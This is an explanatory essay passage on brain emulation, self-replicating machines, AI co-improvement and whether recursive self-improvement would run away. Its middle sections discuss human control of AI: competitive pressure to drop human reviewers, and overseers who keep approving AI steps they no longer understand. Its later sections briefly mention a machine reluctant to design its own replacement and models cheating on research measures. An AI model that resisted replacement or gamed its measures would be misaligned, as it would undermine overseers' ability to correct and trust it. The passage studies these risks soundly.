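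One could reply that nobody has to merge, and that ordinary people also change a great deal between childhood and old age. But Moravec thought the incentive to swap one's own talents for better ones would be "overwhelming". Those who refused would keep their identity but fall behind, the outcome mind transfer was supposed to prevent. So his argument supports, at most, a long life as oneself for people willing to stop short of full participation.

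### The roadmap for brain emulation

The technical programme that grew from the idea no longer involved a conscious patient. After a 2007 workshop in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a plan to scan dead brain tissue, because scanning a living brain in enough detail looked too hard. The plan has five main steps.

1. **Preserve.** Chemicals fix the brain so that its fine structure survives.
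2. **Scan.** Machines slice the brain and image it. The finest fibres are about 50 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), so most workshop participants wanted a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.
3. **Reconstruct.** Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and identifies cell types and synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals.
4. **Model.** Researchers write equations for the neurons and synapses and work out the values to put in them.
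5. **Run.** A computer runs the model and connects it to a simulated body in a simulated world, or to a robot.

An emulation has to reproduce the brain's behavior through the same internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer well, but when asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

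The plan's main attraction is that nobody needs to understand how a brain produces intelligence. Researchers would need to know only the brain's parts, how they connect and how each part affects its neighbours. For this to work, there must be some level of detail below which finer events can be ignored or averaged. Computers have such a level, so a program can emulate an old games console without tracking the electrons in its chips. Turbulent water does not, because small eddies affect large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulent water in this respect.

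Nobody knows what the level is, so their computing estimates vary enormously. The dates in the table show when they expected $1 million to buy enough processing power. The earlier date follows the trend for supercomputers, and the later one follows the trend for ordinary computers.

| Smallest thing in the model | Operations per second | Memory, terabytes | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008–2023 |
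| Individual neurons and their pulses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019–2042 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033–2068 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 2044–2087 |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 310 trillion | 2111–2201 |

The estimate for simulating electrical states, for example, is 10²² operations per second. It assumes 10¹⁵ compartments (small sections of neurons), each needing 1,000 operations per time step, with 10,000 steps a second. Most workshop participants thought an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between individual neurons and small molecules. The computing power required is still uncertain by a factor of ten million within that range, and even the lowest estimate is above Moravec's highest, 10¹⁴, which was not for an emulation.

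The slower trend has been more accurate so far. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that a billion-dollar project would reach 10¹⁸ operations per second in about 2008 on the supercomputer trend, or 2023 on the trend for ordinary computers. The first supercomputer to reach that speed, Frontier in Tennessee, started up in 2022 and cost about $600 million.

### How much of a brain anyone has mapped

Preserving, scanning and reconstructing together produce a connectome, a map of every neuron and synapse. Complete ones exist only for small animals.

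| Brain or piece | Neurons | Synapses | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans*, whole | 300 | About 5,000 | Complete in 1986 |
| Female fruit fly, brain | 139,255 | About 50 million | Complete in 2024 |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | 125 million | Complete in 2026 |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | About 120,000 | 523 million | People have checked a small fraction |
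| Human temporal cortex, 1 mm³ | About 16,000 | About 150 million | People have fully checked 104 neurons |

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) maps the central nervous system of a male fruit fly. It is the largest complete map by neuron count, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. The team cut the tissue into 66 pieces, and seven electron microscopes then ran for a year, imaging each surface and shaving off a very thin layer to expose the next (UKRI, *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*). Reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*).

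That is roughly half an hour of work per neuron. The human brain has 86 billion neurons and some 100 trillion synapses, according to Gawrylewski in *The brain, solved*. At the fly team's rate, reconstructing it would take about 23 million years of labour, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

AI is reducing this labour quickly. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate for a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. Imaging it would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million, and checking the traces by hand would add $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI methods make at most a tenth as many of the key errors, which brings the cost of checking a cubic millimetre down to about the cost of imaging it. Mapping a whole mouse brain is thus becoming an expensive but ordinary scientific project. A human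 brain has over a thousand times as many neurons, and its images would fill at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes) before compression.

### What the models can do

Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how researchers turn a fly's wiring map into a working model. The simplest version, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, treats each neuron as a leaky container that fills with charge. In simplified form, the voltage Vᵢ of neuron i changes according to

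τ dVᵢ/dt = −(Vᵢ − V₀) + w Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t)

Here V₀ is the resting voltage, τ sets how slowly charge leaks away, and sⱼ(t) is the train of pulses from neuron j. Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from j to i, with a minus sign if j inhibits its targets. When Vᵢ reaches a threshold, neuron i sends out a pulse and resets. Shiu's team gave every neuron the same properties, found one number, w, by trial and error, and took everything else from the map.

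Even though the model was crude, when the researchers switched on its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons a fly uses to feed. Models of this kind also predict which circuits take part in grooming. This is good evidence that wiring alone carries a lot of information about behaviour, at least in flies.

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of the female fly's brain to a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the simulated fly walked and groomed its antennae with 91% accuracy, but that it cannot form memories because its connections never change. In September the male fly's map set off a craze for videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault looked into them and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The fly that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had trained on a single track and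 made little use of what it saw. In other demonstrations, a separate AI program performed much of the task.

Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed a tougher test, in which researchers train an insect or snail, scan it, and check whether the emulation remembers the training. Eon's demonstration did not attempt anything like this. A model that bases the strength of a connection on the number of synapses may miss much of what training changes.

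The results for the worm are more sobering. It has only 300 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring map for forty years. Zanichelli and colleagues describe models that reproduce its zigzag crawl and others that predict its neural activity for about twenty seconds, but none reproduces the worm's full behaviour, which includes learning to avoid smells it associates with harm.

One reason is that a wiring map lacks much of what a model needs. It shows where synapses are, but not exactly how strong they are, how long signals take to cross them or how readily each neuron fires. It also contains little about the chemicals that spread through the brain and change the behavior of whole groups of neurons, or about the rules by which connections change. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an experiment that measured this gap. Researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded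 how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often did not follow the routes that the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses.

The fly may be an unusually favourable case. Mineault points out that brains differ little from one fly to another and that their wiring accounts for most of what flies do, whereas the mammalian cortex depends far more on learning. People would most want a transfer to preserve things they have learned, such as their memories and attachments. Success with innate fly behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the method could preserve a person.

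### Which step holds up the rest

Sandberg and Bostrom expected the main obstacles to be computing power and the money for large scanning facilities. Computing has turned out to be less of a problem than they feared, at least for simple models. A single graphics processor can simulate a whole insect brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain would need about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which one modern chip can supply, and one to two terabytes of memory, which would take several chips. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but these used simplified neurons and did not reproduce any real person's wiring.

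Modelling is the step that limits progress, because researchers lack the data to fill in the equations. They can scan dead tissue slowly, but they have to record activity while the animal is alive. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about 1% of a mouse's, and most are too slow to catch individual pulses. Recording alone is often not enough, because many different settings of a model can produce the same activity, so researchers also have to stimulate neurons and see what changes.

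Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to measure everything in worms, fish and flies, learn how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, and then apply what they learn to larger brains that nobody can record in full. The summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that faithful models of brains with fewer than a million neurons are increasingly plausible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. For a human brain, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says "likely a few decades".

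Both forecasts involve people who work in the field, and the field's record is a reason for caution. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project later pursued related goals with about €1 billion. The State of Brain Emulation Report's website says the effort produced useful tools and data, but that several of its goals proved harder than expected. The forecast for humans also assumes that a rule learned from flies and fish will hold for people, which nobody can yet test.

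### Artificial intelligence will probably arrive first

Sandberg and Bostrom listed AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation, and AI now looks very likely to do so. AI models already do expert work in mathematics and programming, while no emulation can yet do everything a worm does. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Emulation has also lost much of its main advantage, which was that engineers could copy intelligence without understanding it. Companies now train language models without understanding in detail how the models work, and text is far easier to collect than brain tissue.

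*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* considers the hope that emulated people could provide large amounts of trustworthy human thinking while superintelligence is being developed. Forecasts put emulation a few decades away, so it is doubtful that it will arrive in time. The most likely way to speed it up is AI itself, which already traces most of the neurons.

Moravec's proposed operation needs a robot surgeon that can write a working model of living brain tissue while the patient waits, so it assumes that very capable machines come first. For a time, people would be left out of the machines' progress, as he feared. Whether they could later join would depend on whether the machines, or whoever controlled them, chose to help.

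## The case for self-building machines as tools under human direction

Moravec assumed that machines able to build and improve themselves would eventually run their own affairs, but other enthusiasts expected people to stay in charge. In a 1972 lecture that Freitas and Merkle quote, the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined an "egg machine" that would multiply into an industrial complex able to build cities, launch spaceships or raise chickens. Dyson warned that unwise use could bring ecological disaster, but he thought the machine could end scarcity and that its programs would "remain always under human control".

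On this view, people can have what such machines produce without making the machines humanity's successors. Biology offers some support. Freitas and Merkle point out that people already rely on replicators, including crops, yeast and the engineered bacteria that have made human insulin since 1982. But none of these organisms designs its own offspring, so they are a much better precedent for self-replication than for self-improvement.

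### Why replication attracts engineers

Suppose a factory can build a copy of itself in a year, and every copy can do the same. After ten years there will be 1,024 factories, compared with 11 if only the original builds copies, provided there are enough materials, energy and space. The owner pays for the first factory and after that mainly for materials and energy. The saving is largest where transport is expensive, which is why NASA studied a self-replicating factory for the Moon in 1980.

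Very small machines could double in number much faster, because a short arm can move back and forth more quickly than a long one. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler built his book *Engines of Creation* (1986) around this idea. Freitas and Merkle reproduce his description of an "assembler", a box smaller than a living cell with a robot arm about a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring molecules to the arm, and a tape controls where the arm puts them.

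Drexler estimated that a complete replicator, with several arms, a tape reader and a simple computer, would need fewer than 150 million atoms, but he assumed a billion to be safe. An arm that placed a million atoms a second would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion replicators. In less than a day they would weigh a ton.

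Nobody has built an assembler, so these are design figures, not measurements. The design also carries its own description, as von Neumann's does. An assembler would need only chemicals and energy from outside, and if it could get those from nature, it would not need people.

### How fast a runaway could go

Drexler himself warned in his book that tough replicators able to feed on many kinds of natural matter could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became known as grey goo.

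Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast it could happen. He assumed that the smallest replicator able to live off natural matter would have about 70 million atoms and copy itself in 100 seconds. If every new part starts work as soon as it is complete, a mass M₀ of replicators grows to a mass M in the time

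t = τ ln(M/M₀)

where τ is the copying time. One replicator weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, and the carbon in all living things would be enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of them. The logarithm comes to about 76, so in theory the replicators could consume the biosphere in 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

Distance would not slow replicators much if someone wanted them to spread. They would take about 30 days to cover the Earth by drifting on the wind from a single site, but only 40 minutes from a million sites. A shortage of sulphur might slow copying by a factor of up to 41 in the designs Freitas examined.

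Heat is a much stricter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicator gives off about 100 million joules, most of which would stay near the surface. If the last doubling took six hours, the Earth's surface would reach roughly 730 °C and the replicators' food would burn. Water would boil unless the last doubling took at least 12 days. A runaway that warmed the planet by only 4 °C would take about 20 months, and Freitas thought monitors would detect even that much warming in time for people to respond.

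The result depends heavily on the figure for waste heat. Drexler thought machines that give off a thousandth as much heat were possible in theory. Such machines could complete the last doubling in about 1,000 seconds without boiling water. Freitas replied that no known design comes close to that efficiency, and that early machines would probably be no more efficient than living things. Plants and microbes use about 38 million joules to fix a kilogram of carbon, which suggests his assumption is reasonable for early machines but is little evidence about later ones.

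Freitas was also more confident of early warning in some cases than in others. Airborne replicators that lived on sunlight and carbon dioxide could go from blocking 1% of sunlight, about the least that instruments could then detect, to blocking nearly all of it in three and a half hours. He argued that dust monitors could find them sooner and that the replicators' growth would slow once they shaded one another. That defence works only if someone has already built the monitors and the means to respond.

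Freitas considered an accidental runaway highly unlikely, because a machine that can consume almost any living thing would take long and deliberate effort to design. Even so, he called for an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that forage for themselves, while wanting research on other kinds to continue.

### Replicators that cannot live on their own

Engineers can leave out some of the components of von Neumann's machine and still get doubling.

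In what Freitas and Merkle call the broadcast architecture, one central computer holds the plans and sends instructions to a large number of simple constructors. The constructors store no description and need no copier. Each one carries out the current instruction and stops working if the signal stops. Similarly, the DNA in a cell's nucleus sends out chemical messages that up to ten million ribosomes follow. The arrangement also has commercial advantages, because the part that has to replicate is smaller and simpler, and the operator can switch all the constructors to a new product at once.

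Designers can also make the machines depend on a part or chemical that does not exist in nature, so that a replicator that escaped would soon run out of it. Engineers call this part or chemical a "vitamin", after the nutrients that animals must get from their food.

The American company Zyvex combined both methods in a scheme called exponential assembly. Tiny robot arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, and their number keeps doubling until the surfaces are full. But as Freitas and Merkle explain, the arms need parts made by other machines, as well as outside power and control signals, so no arm can operate alone.

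Designers also have to prevent evolution, since a change in a machine's description could remove a safeguard and pass to every later copy. The Foresight Guidelines, which nanotechnology researchers drew up in 1999 and 2000, recommend encrypting any description that a replicator carries. A copying error would then scramble the whole description instead of altering one feature, and the resulting machine would not work. The guidelines also suggest programming an expiry date into each device. Dyson found the guidelines "a bit too cautious" but noted that people could relax them later.

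Drexler eventually moved away from small free-standing replicators altogether. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he complained that fear of runaway machines had distracted people from more serious questions. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that machines that do not replicate themselves would be a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things from molecules. Small machines could stay fixed inside a factory, each doing one job. The factory could still double capacity by making the parts for a second factory, but only when its operators ordered this and supplied the materials.

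Phoenix and Drexler accepted that runaway replicators were physically possible, though not with the tools of 2004. They worried more about the weapons that people might use self-building factories to make. Human direction does not protect against that, because the people directing the factories would be the ones ordering the weapons.

A safe design also cannot stop someone from building an unsafe one. Freitas and Merkle therefore want the law to prohibit any replicator that could evolve or compete with living things for resources. They oppose a ban on research because they think it would fail and would mainly slow down the responsible groups working on defences. But if a research ban would fail, a ban on dangerous replicators might fail too, so their position relies on those defences being ready in time.

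The broadcast architecture keeps the constructors dependent on a controller, but that controller could be an AI system. People would then direct the factory only to the extent that they direct the AI.

### AI as a research partner

Engineers can make a constructor safe by keeping it simple, but they can't do this with an AI that does research, which is useful because it can plan and judge. The proposals for AI are therefore about how to divide the work.

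*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025), a position paper from Meta's research laboratory FAIR, proposes "co-improvement", in which developers would build AI systems to do AI research with people instead of replacing them. People and AI would together choose problems, design tests and experiments, analyse failures, and work out what values the AI should have. Each side should improve the other, so the people would become better researchers too.

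Many researchers already use AI to write code. Weston and Foerster accept that general progress in AI makes it a better collaborator, but they argue that targeted work would achieve much more. AI became good at coding partly because companies measured coding ability and trained models to improve it. Developers could do the same for skills such as finding a promising question or spotting a flawed experiment. The aim would be better research, whereas they think some fully automated "AI scientist" projects aim for more papers.

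Supporters expect research by people and AI together to be faster than research by AI alone. Past breakthroughs often combined new data with a new method, as when the neural network AlexNet learned to recognise objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Finding such combinations took people years and many dead ends. Because people and AI are currently good at different things, a joint team should find the next one sooner. Working together should also be safer, because people can see where the research is going and change its direction. An autonomous system might pursue a badly stated goal that leaves out what people need.

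Weston and Foerster offer no experiment that compares the two approaches, so the claim about speed is a prediction. It also applies only for a limited time, because they expect AI to outpace people "in more and more dimensions" and successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. They still want people to remain a necessary part of all kinds of decision-making, but once AI can do the research alone, people will be necessary only if someone insists on it.

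Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published in June 2026, describes three possible futures.

- **Progress stalls.** Better models may need an idea that nobody has had yet, or chips and electricity may run short. Existing AI would still spread and change the economy. Anthropic considers this unlikely.
- **AI does most of the work.** People continue to set research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.
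- **AI systems build their own successors.** The supply of compute, together with how efficiently the systems use it, sets the pace. People mostly oversee and check the work.

Anthropic thinks the evidence points towards the middle future, in which AI does most of the work under human direction, because its models carry out well-defined research tasks very well but still lag behind people in choosing which goals to pursue. It does not promise that this will last, and suggests that good research judgement may be one more ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires.

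### When people become the slow step

The more work AI does, the more the remaining human part holds up the rest. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If machines do a share p of a job and do it s times faster than before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose people keep 5% of the work. If AI does the other 95% twice as fast, the whole job goes 1.9 times as fast. If AI does it 100 times as fast, the whole job goes about 17 times as fast, and even a much faster AI couldn't raise that above 20. Now suppose a rival also gives AI the last 5%, and AI does it equally well. The rival's advantage is 5% when AI doubles the speed of work, but nearly sixfold when AI works 100 times as fast. The temptation to remove people therefore grows as AI improves.

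Anthropic's engineers merge so much AI-written code that human review has already become a bottleneck, and an AI reviewer now also reads every proposed change.

Competition could push developers to start recursive self-improvement even when they would all be better off if none did. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) models two developers who each decide whether to start. Starting gives a developer a benefit of 1 and does expected damage r to each of them. If r is 3/4, each developer gains 1/4 by starting, whatever the other does. But if both start, each ends up with 1 − 2r = −1/2, while each would have had 0 if neither had started. If r is greater than 1, starting hurts even the developer who does it, so neither should start.

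The game changes if two runaways would be no worse than one, for instance because either would ruin everything. Conitzer shows that with r = 3/2, a developer should hold back if the other holds back, but start if the other has started. Both would then hold back if each were confident that the other would. Anthropic's position fits this version of the game, since the company says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

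Weston and Foerster answer that people speed the work up, so a developer who removed them would fall behind. This is a good answer as long as people contribute something AI can't, but Weston and Foerster themselves forecast that this will become less and less true. Anthropic adds that organisations may get better at finding and clearing bottlenecks. This would help, but one obvious way to clear a bottleneck caused by people is to remove them from the process.

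Makers of physical replicators face less of this pressure than AI developers, who may have to give up a lot of speed to keep people in charge. If Phoenix and Drexler are right that dependent factories are simpler and more efficient, a manufacturer loses nothing by choosing one.

### When nobody can follow the work

Even if a developer keeps people in charge, those people may have little real control. Conitzer considers an arrangement in which AI does everything except supply its own hardware and approve its own next steps. The people who approve the steps might gradually stop understanding them but keep approving them because the AI argues that the steps are safe.

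He compares them to a judge deciding whether to grant bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program on a familiar question, people will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI's argument about an even more capable AI. At the extreme, he suggests, asking people for guidance might be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can express a preference about dinner or the park, but it has no idea what such a move involves.

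Weston and Foerster would reply that people who take part in research understand it better than people who only approve the results, like the judge who sees only a label. This makes co-improvement more promising than approval alone, but people would have to learn at roughly the pace of the research. Conitzer doubts that they could keep up if self-improvement became very rapid, even if the AI tried to help them.

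Anthropic answers that people and AI would together build systems to verify the AI's work. Such systems are most useful when checking the work is much simpler than doing it. A short program can check a long mathematical proof line by line, so a person can trust the result without following the argument. Weston and Foerster hope that AI with superhuman skill in the theory of machine learning could help make AI provably safe. However, a proof establishes only the property someone wrote down, and Conitzer notes that several recent safety failures were of kinds researchers had not clearly foreseen.

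People could also keep control of the chips and electricity an AI system runs on, much as the operator of a broadcast system controls the signal. They could then stop the AI system without understanding its research, but they would still need a way to tell when to stop it.

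## Whether self-improvement would run away or stall: the arguments

People who can cut off an AI system's electricity need time to recognize that they should. How much time they would have depends on how fast AI systems improve once they can improve themselves. I. J. Good expected an intelligence explosion. His critics think the process would be gradual or would stall, for reasons that include a shortage of good ideas and the three months it takes to make a chip.

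### Good's argument

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good gave an early version of the argument that self-improvement would run away. Once a machine is "good enough", people can use it to design an even better one, and an explosion follows. This leaves open how good the machine must be. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good avoided the difficulty by starting with a machine that beats people at everything.

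1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines design better ones in turn, and each round brings a gain that is large enough and quick enough to keep the process going.
5. So there will be an intelligence explosion, and machines will leave human intelligence far behind.

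Good left the fourth step unstated and thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the third. This does seem to hold for the first round of improvement, since a machine that is a far better designer than the people who designed it can presumably improve on their work. But the argument requires the machine to be sufficiently better at designing machines, and defining it as better than people at everything does not guarantee that.

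Suppose the second machine scores 10 points higher than the first on some scale of ability, the third gains another 5, the fourth another 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none reaches 20 points above the first. An explosion requires gains that do not shrink like this, or rounds of improvement that get shorter fast enough to make up for it.

### What Yudkowsky and Chalmers added

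The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky relaxed the first premise. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) credits him with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" and describes his idea of a "seed AI", a system that sets off the process. A seed needs enough skill at programming and AI design to improve itself, even if it does not surpass people at everything. The improved version then continues the process. This makes the argument easier to start, but a seed with modest abilities has more improving to do, so the conclusion is harder to reach and depends even more on the fourth step.

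The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, still explains the idea by quoting Good, who called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". In 2011 the trading firm Jane Street hosted a debate on the subject between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson thought progress comes from many small improvements that firms copy and buy from one another, so a single system would be unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else. Jane Street announced a second debate in 2026, according to a notice in Patel (2026), *Noam Brown*.

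The philosopher David Chalmers made the argument more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguishes AI at the human level; AI+, which is more intelligent than any person; and AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that each will lead to the next unless something gets in the way. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and complained on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers would not define his terms. The published paper does define them, although nobody knows how to measure the gap in intelligence between a person and a mouse.

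An important condition in Chalmers's paper is that people must create AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one that produces more intelligent systems when they improve it. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers notes that doing it better does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation has a similar weakness, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Training neural networks, the present method, has been extendible so far, since larger models trained on more and better data have generally been more capable.

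The other condition is the step missing from Good's argument. Chalmers calls it the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence has to bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Most objections to an intelligence explosion are reasons to doubt this thesis, though some dispute earlier steps in the argument.

### One mind against a civilisation

François Chollet, a French AI researcher then at Google, disputed the first premise in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, denying that intelligence is something a single machine could simply have a great deal of. He argued that a mind is adapted to a body, its surroundings and the problems that come up there, and that a child who grows up without human contact never properly learns to speak. In his view, most of what clever people can do comes from the language, books, tools and colleagues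 that their civilisation gives them.

Good's definition has a gap because it compares the machine with "any man", whereas thousands of people build an AI system, using chips and software made by many thousands more. A machine could outdo each of them individually and still add little more than one excellent employee would.

One reply is that a company can run many copies of a system. In February 2026, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from the American think tank FAI, predicted that automation would within a year or two raise each leading laboratory's effective workforce from thousands to tens of thousands, and then hundreds of thousands. A workforce of that size can divide its labour as a society does, and it starts with much of civilisation's written knowledge.

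Chollet also pointed out that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to more discoveries. By his account it has advanced at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists has grown enormously. That is a good reason not to assume that feedback always produces an explosion. But a better AI model is itself a better researcher and can run in as many copies as there are chips for, while a university cannot turn a discovery directly into more scientists. The comparison is strongest for research that depends on the physical world, because copies of a model still have to learn how materials and people behave through experiments, which can't go faster than the materials and people respond.

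### Harder ideas and slow steps

Someone can accept that machines will improve themselves and still deny that anything dramatic will follow. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad divides the hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, which is the general intelligence of artificial agents; the claim that its growth will accelerate; and the claim that this acceleration will cause a break in human history. His main objections are to the claim that growth will accelerate.

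One argument that self-improvement would stall is that good ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each later one takes more work. A machine twice as good at design as its predecessor may face a problem three times as hard, so its successor would arrive later or be a smaller improvement. This argument contradicts the proportionality thesis.

It does not show that growth must slow down, though, because the research force would also be growing. Past researchers faced increasingly hard problems with a workforce that grew only as fast as people could recruit and train it. If each generation of AI supplies more and better researchers, the outcome depends on whether they multiply faster than the problems get harder, which has to be measured. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that the feedback would have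 to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, but allows that better data could change this estimate.

Thorstad's other objection concerns bottlenecks of the kind Amdahl's law describes. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, the programmer George Hotz (geohot, 2026) gives examples from his company, comma, which makes a device about as complex as a mobile phone. Suppliers send the wrong part, a component fails after twenty minutes, or a chip warps in the oven. Cheap shipping from China takes three weeks by boat, and no amount of intelligence will speed it up. Making a chip takes about three months.

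Hotz used to believe in a sudden takeoff. He still thinks machines, or some hybrid of machines and people, will probably succeed humanity in the long run, so he disagrees with Moravec mostly about the timing.

Better thinking can shorten some of these delays indirectly. A designer who gets the product right the first time needs one three-month production run instead of four. More importantly, AI can also improve without new hardware, when someone finds a way to train a better model on the same chips. Researchers call a runaway based on such improvements a "software-only singularity". It would not have to wait for the boat or the chip factory, but compute could still limit it, because researchers have to test their ideas in experiments that compete for the same fixed supply.

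### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Good's second premise is that designing machines is an intellectual activity, but a good deal of engineering is closer to a craft. In *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)*, Wang divides technology into tools, instructions and "process knowledge", meaning what an experienced workforce knows how to do. His example is the semiconductor industry, where the three leading firms of the time, TSMC, Intel and Samsung, each invested more than $10 billion a year. A newcomer with the same machines and manuals would still lack the people who know what to do when the results come out wrong.

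The sociologist Harry Collins found the same thing on a smaller scale when he studied scientists trying to build a new kind of laser. DevelopSense's *Tacit Knowledge Transfer Makes the News* quotes a *Guardian* column reporting that nobody got the laser to work without having spent time in a laboratory that already had a working one. If an AI system learns mainly from text, it will not have this knowledge. The knowledge is also scattered across many firms, which supports Hanson's doubt that one system could pull ahead of the whole economy.

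However, machines can learn things that nobody has written down. Neural networks routinely pick up skills that no one can state as rules, such as recognising a face. They do need access to the work itself, but in AI research they have it, since most of the work consists of code and experiments on computers. A model used there is like a visitor to the laboratory with the working laser. Once one copy has learned a skill, a company can give that skill to all the others much faster than a senior engineer can train an apprentice.

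To make chips, however, the machines would need instruments, robots and the cooperation of the people who now hold the knowledge. The objection therefore gives strong reason to doubt that machines could quickly take over their own supply of hardware, but little reason to doubt runaway self-improvement in software.

### Whether there is a "self" that improves

Salvaggio argues that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" hides the parts of the process that come from outside. An automatic loop of improvement needs a signal that replaces human judgement about what counts as better. Such signals are easy to provide when a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. But the loop also needs a way to change the signal when it stops being useful, and a source of new ideas. Today's AI agents are mostly instances of one trained model, so they tend to converge on the same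 approaches. Salvaggio compares the result to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker until the feedback drowns out everything else.

His evidence is an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from papers that were not yet public, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the attempts. The agents could do the engineering, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses and recognising that an approach had failed, and they did not start over when they should have.

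Good (1962) had already dealt with the purely verbal part of the question by noting that when machines communicate very closely, whether they count as one or several depends only on how we define a machine. He also worried that a selfish machine might not want to design a better replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. His argument applies equally well whether the thing that improves is a single program, a line of successors or a whole laboratory. But if the laboratory includes people, and they supply the judgement and the variety, the process can go no faster than they do. Salvaggio's question is therefore still useful if we treat it as a question about which parts of the work need people.

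One of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part of AI research is turning vague goals into measures that a model cannot satisfy by cheating. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Others could be how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. Improvements on such measures also tend to help with other tasks. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

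An AI that was good at machine learning could presumably improve training data without human experts in every field. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public collections of training text and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and learned to generate useful artificial text, which takes skill in machine learning but little knowledge of other subjects. The study covers only the first stage of training, so it is weaker evidence about the later stages, where models learn to do particular kinds of work and cheating on a measure is a more serious problem.

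### What the results of 2026 changed

Recent results in mathematics have undermined the oldest objection to Good, that a machine can only rearrange what people have taught it and so could never do original research. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

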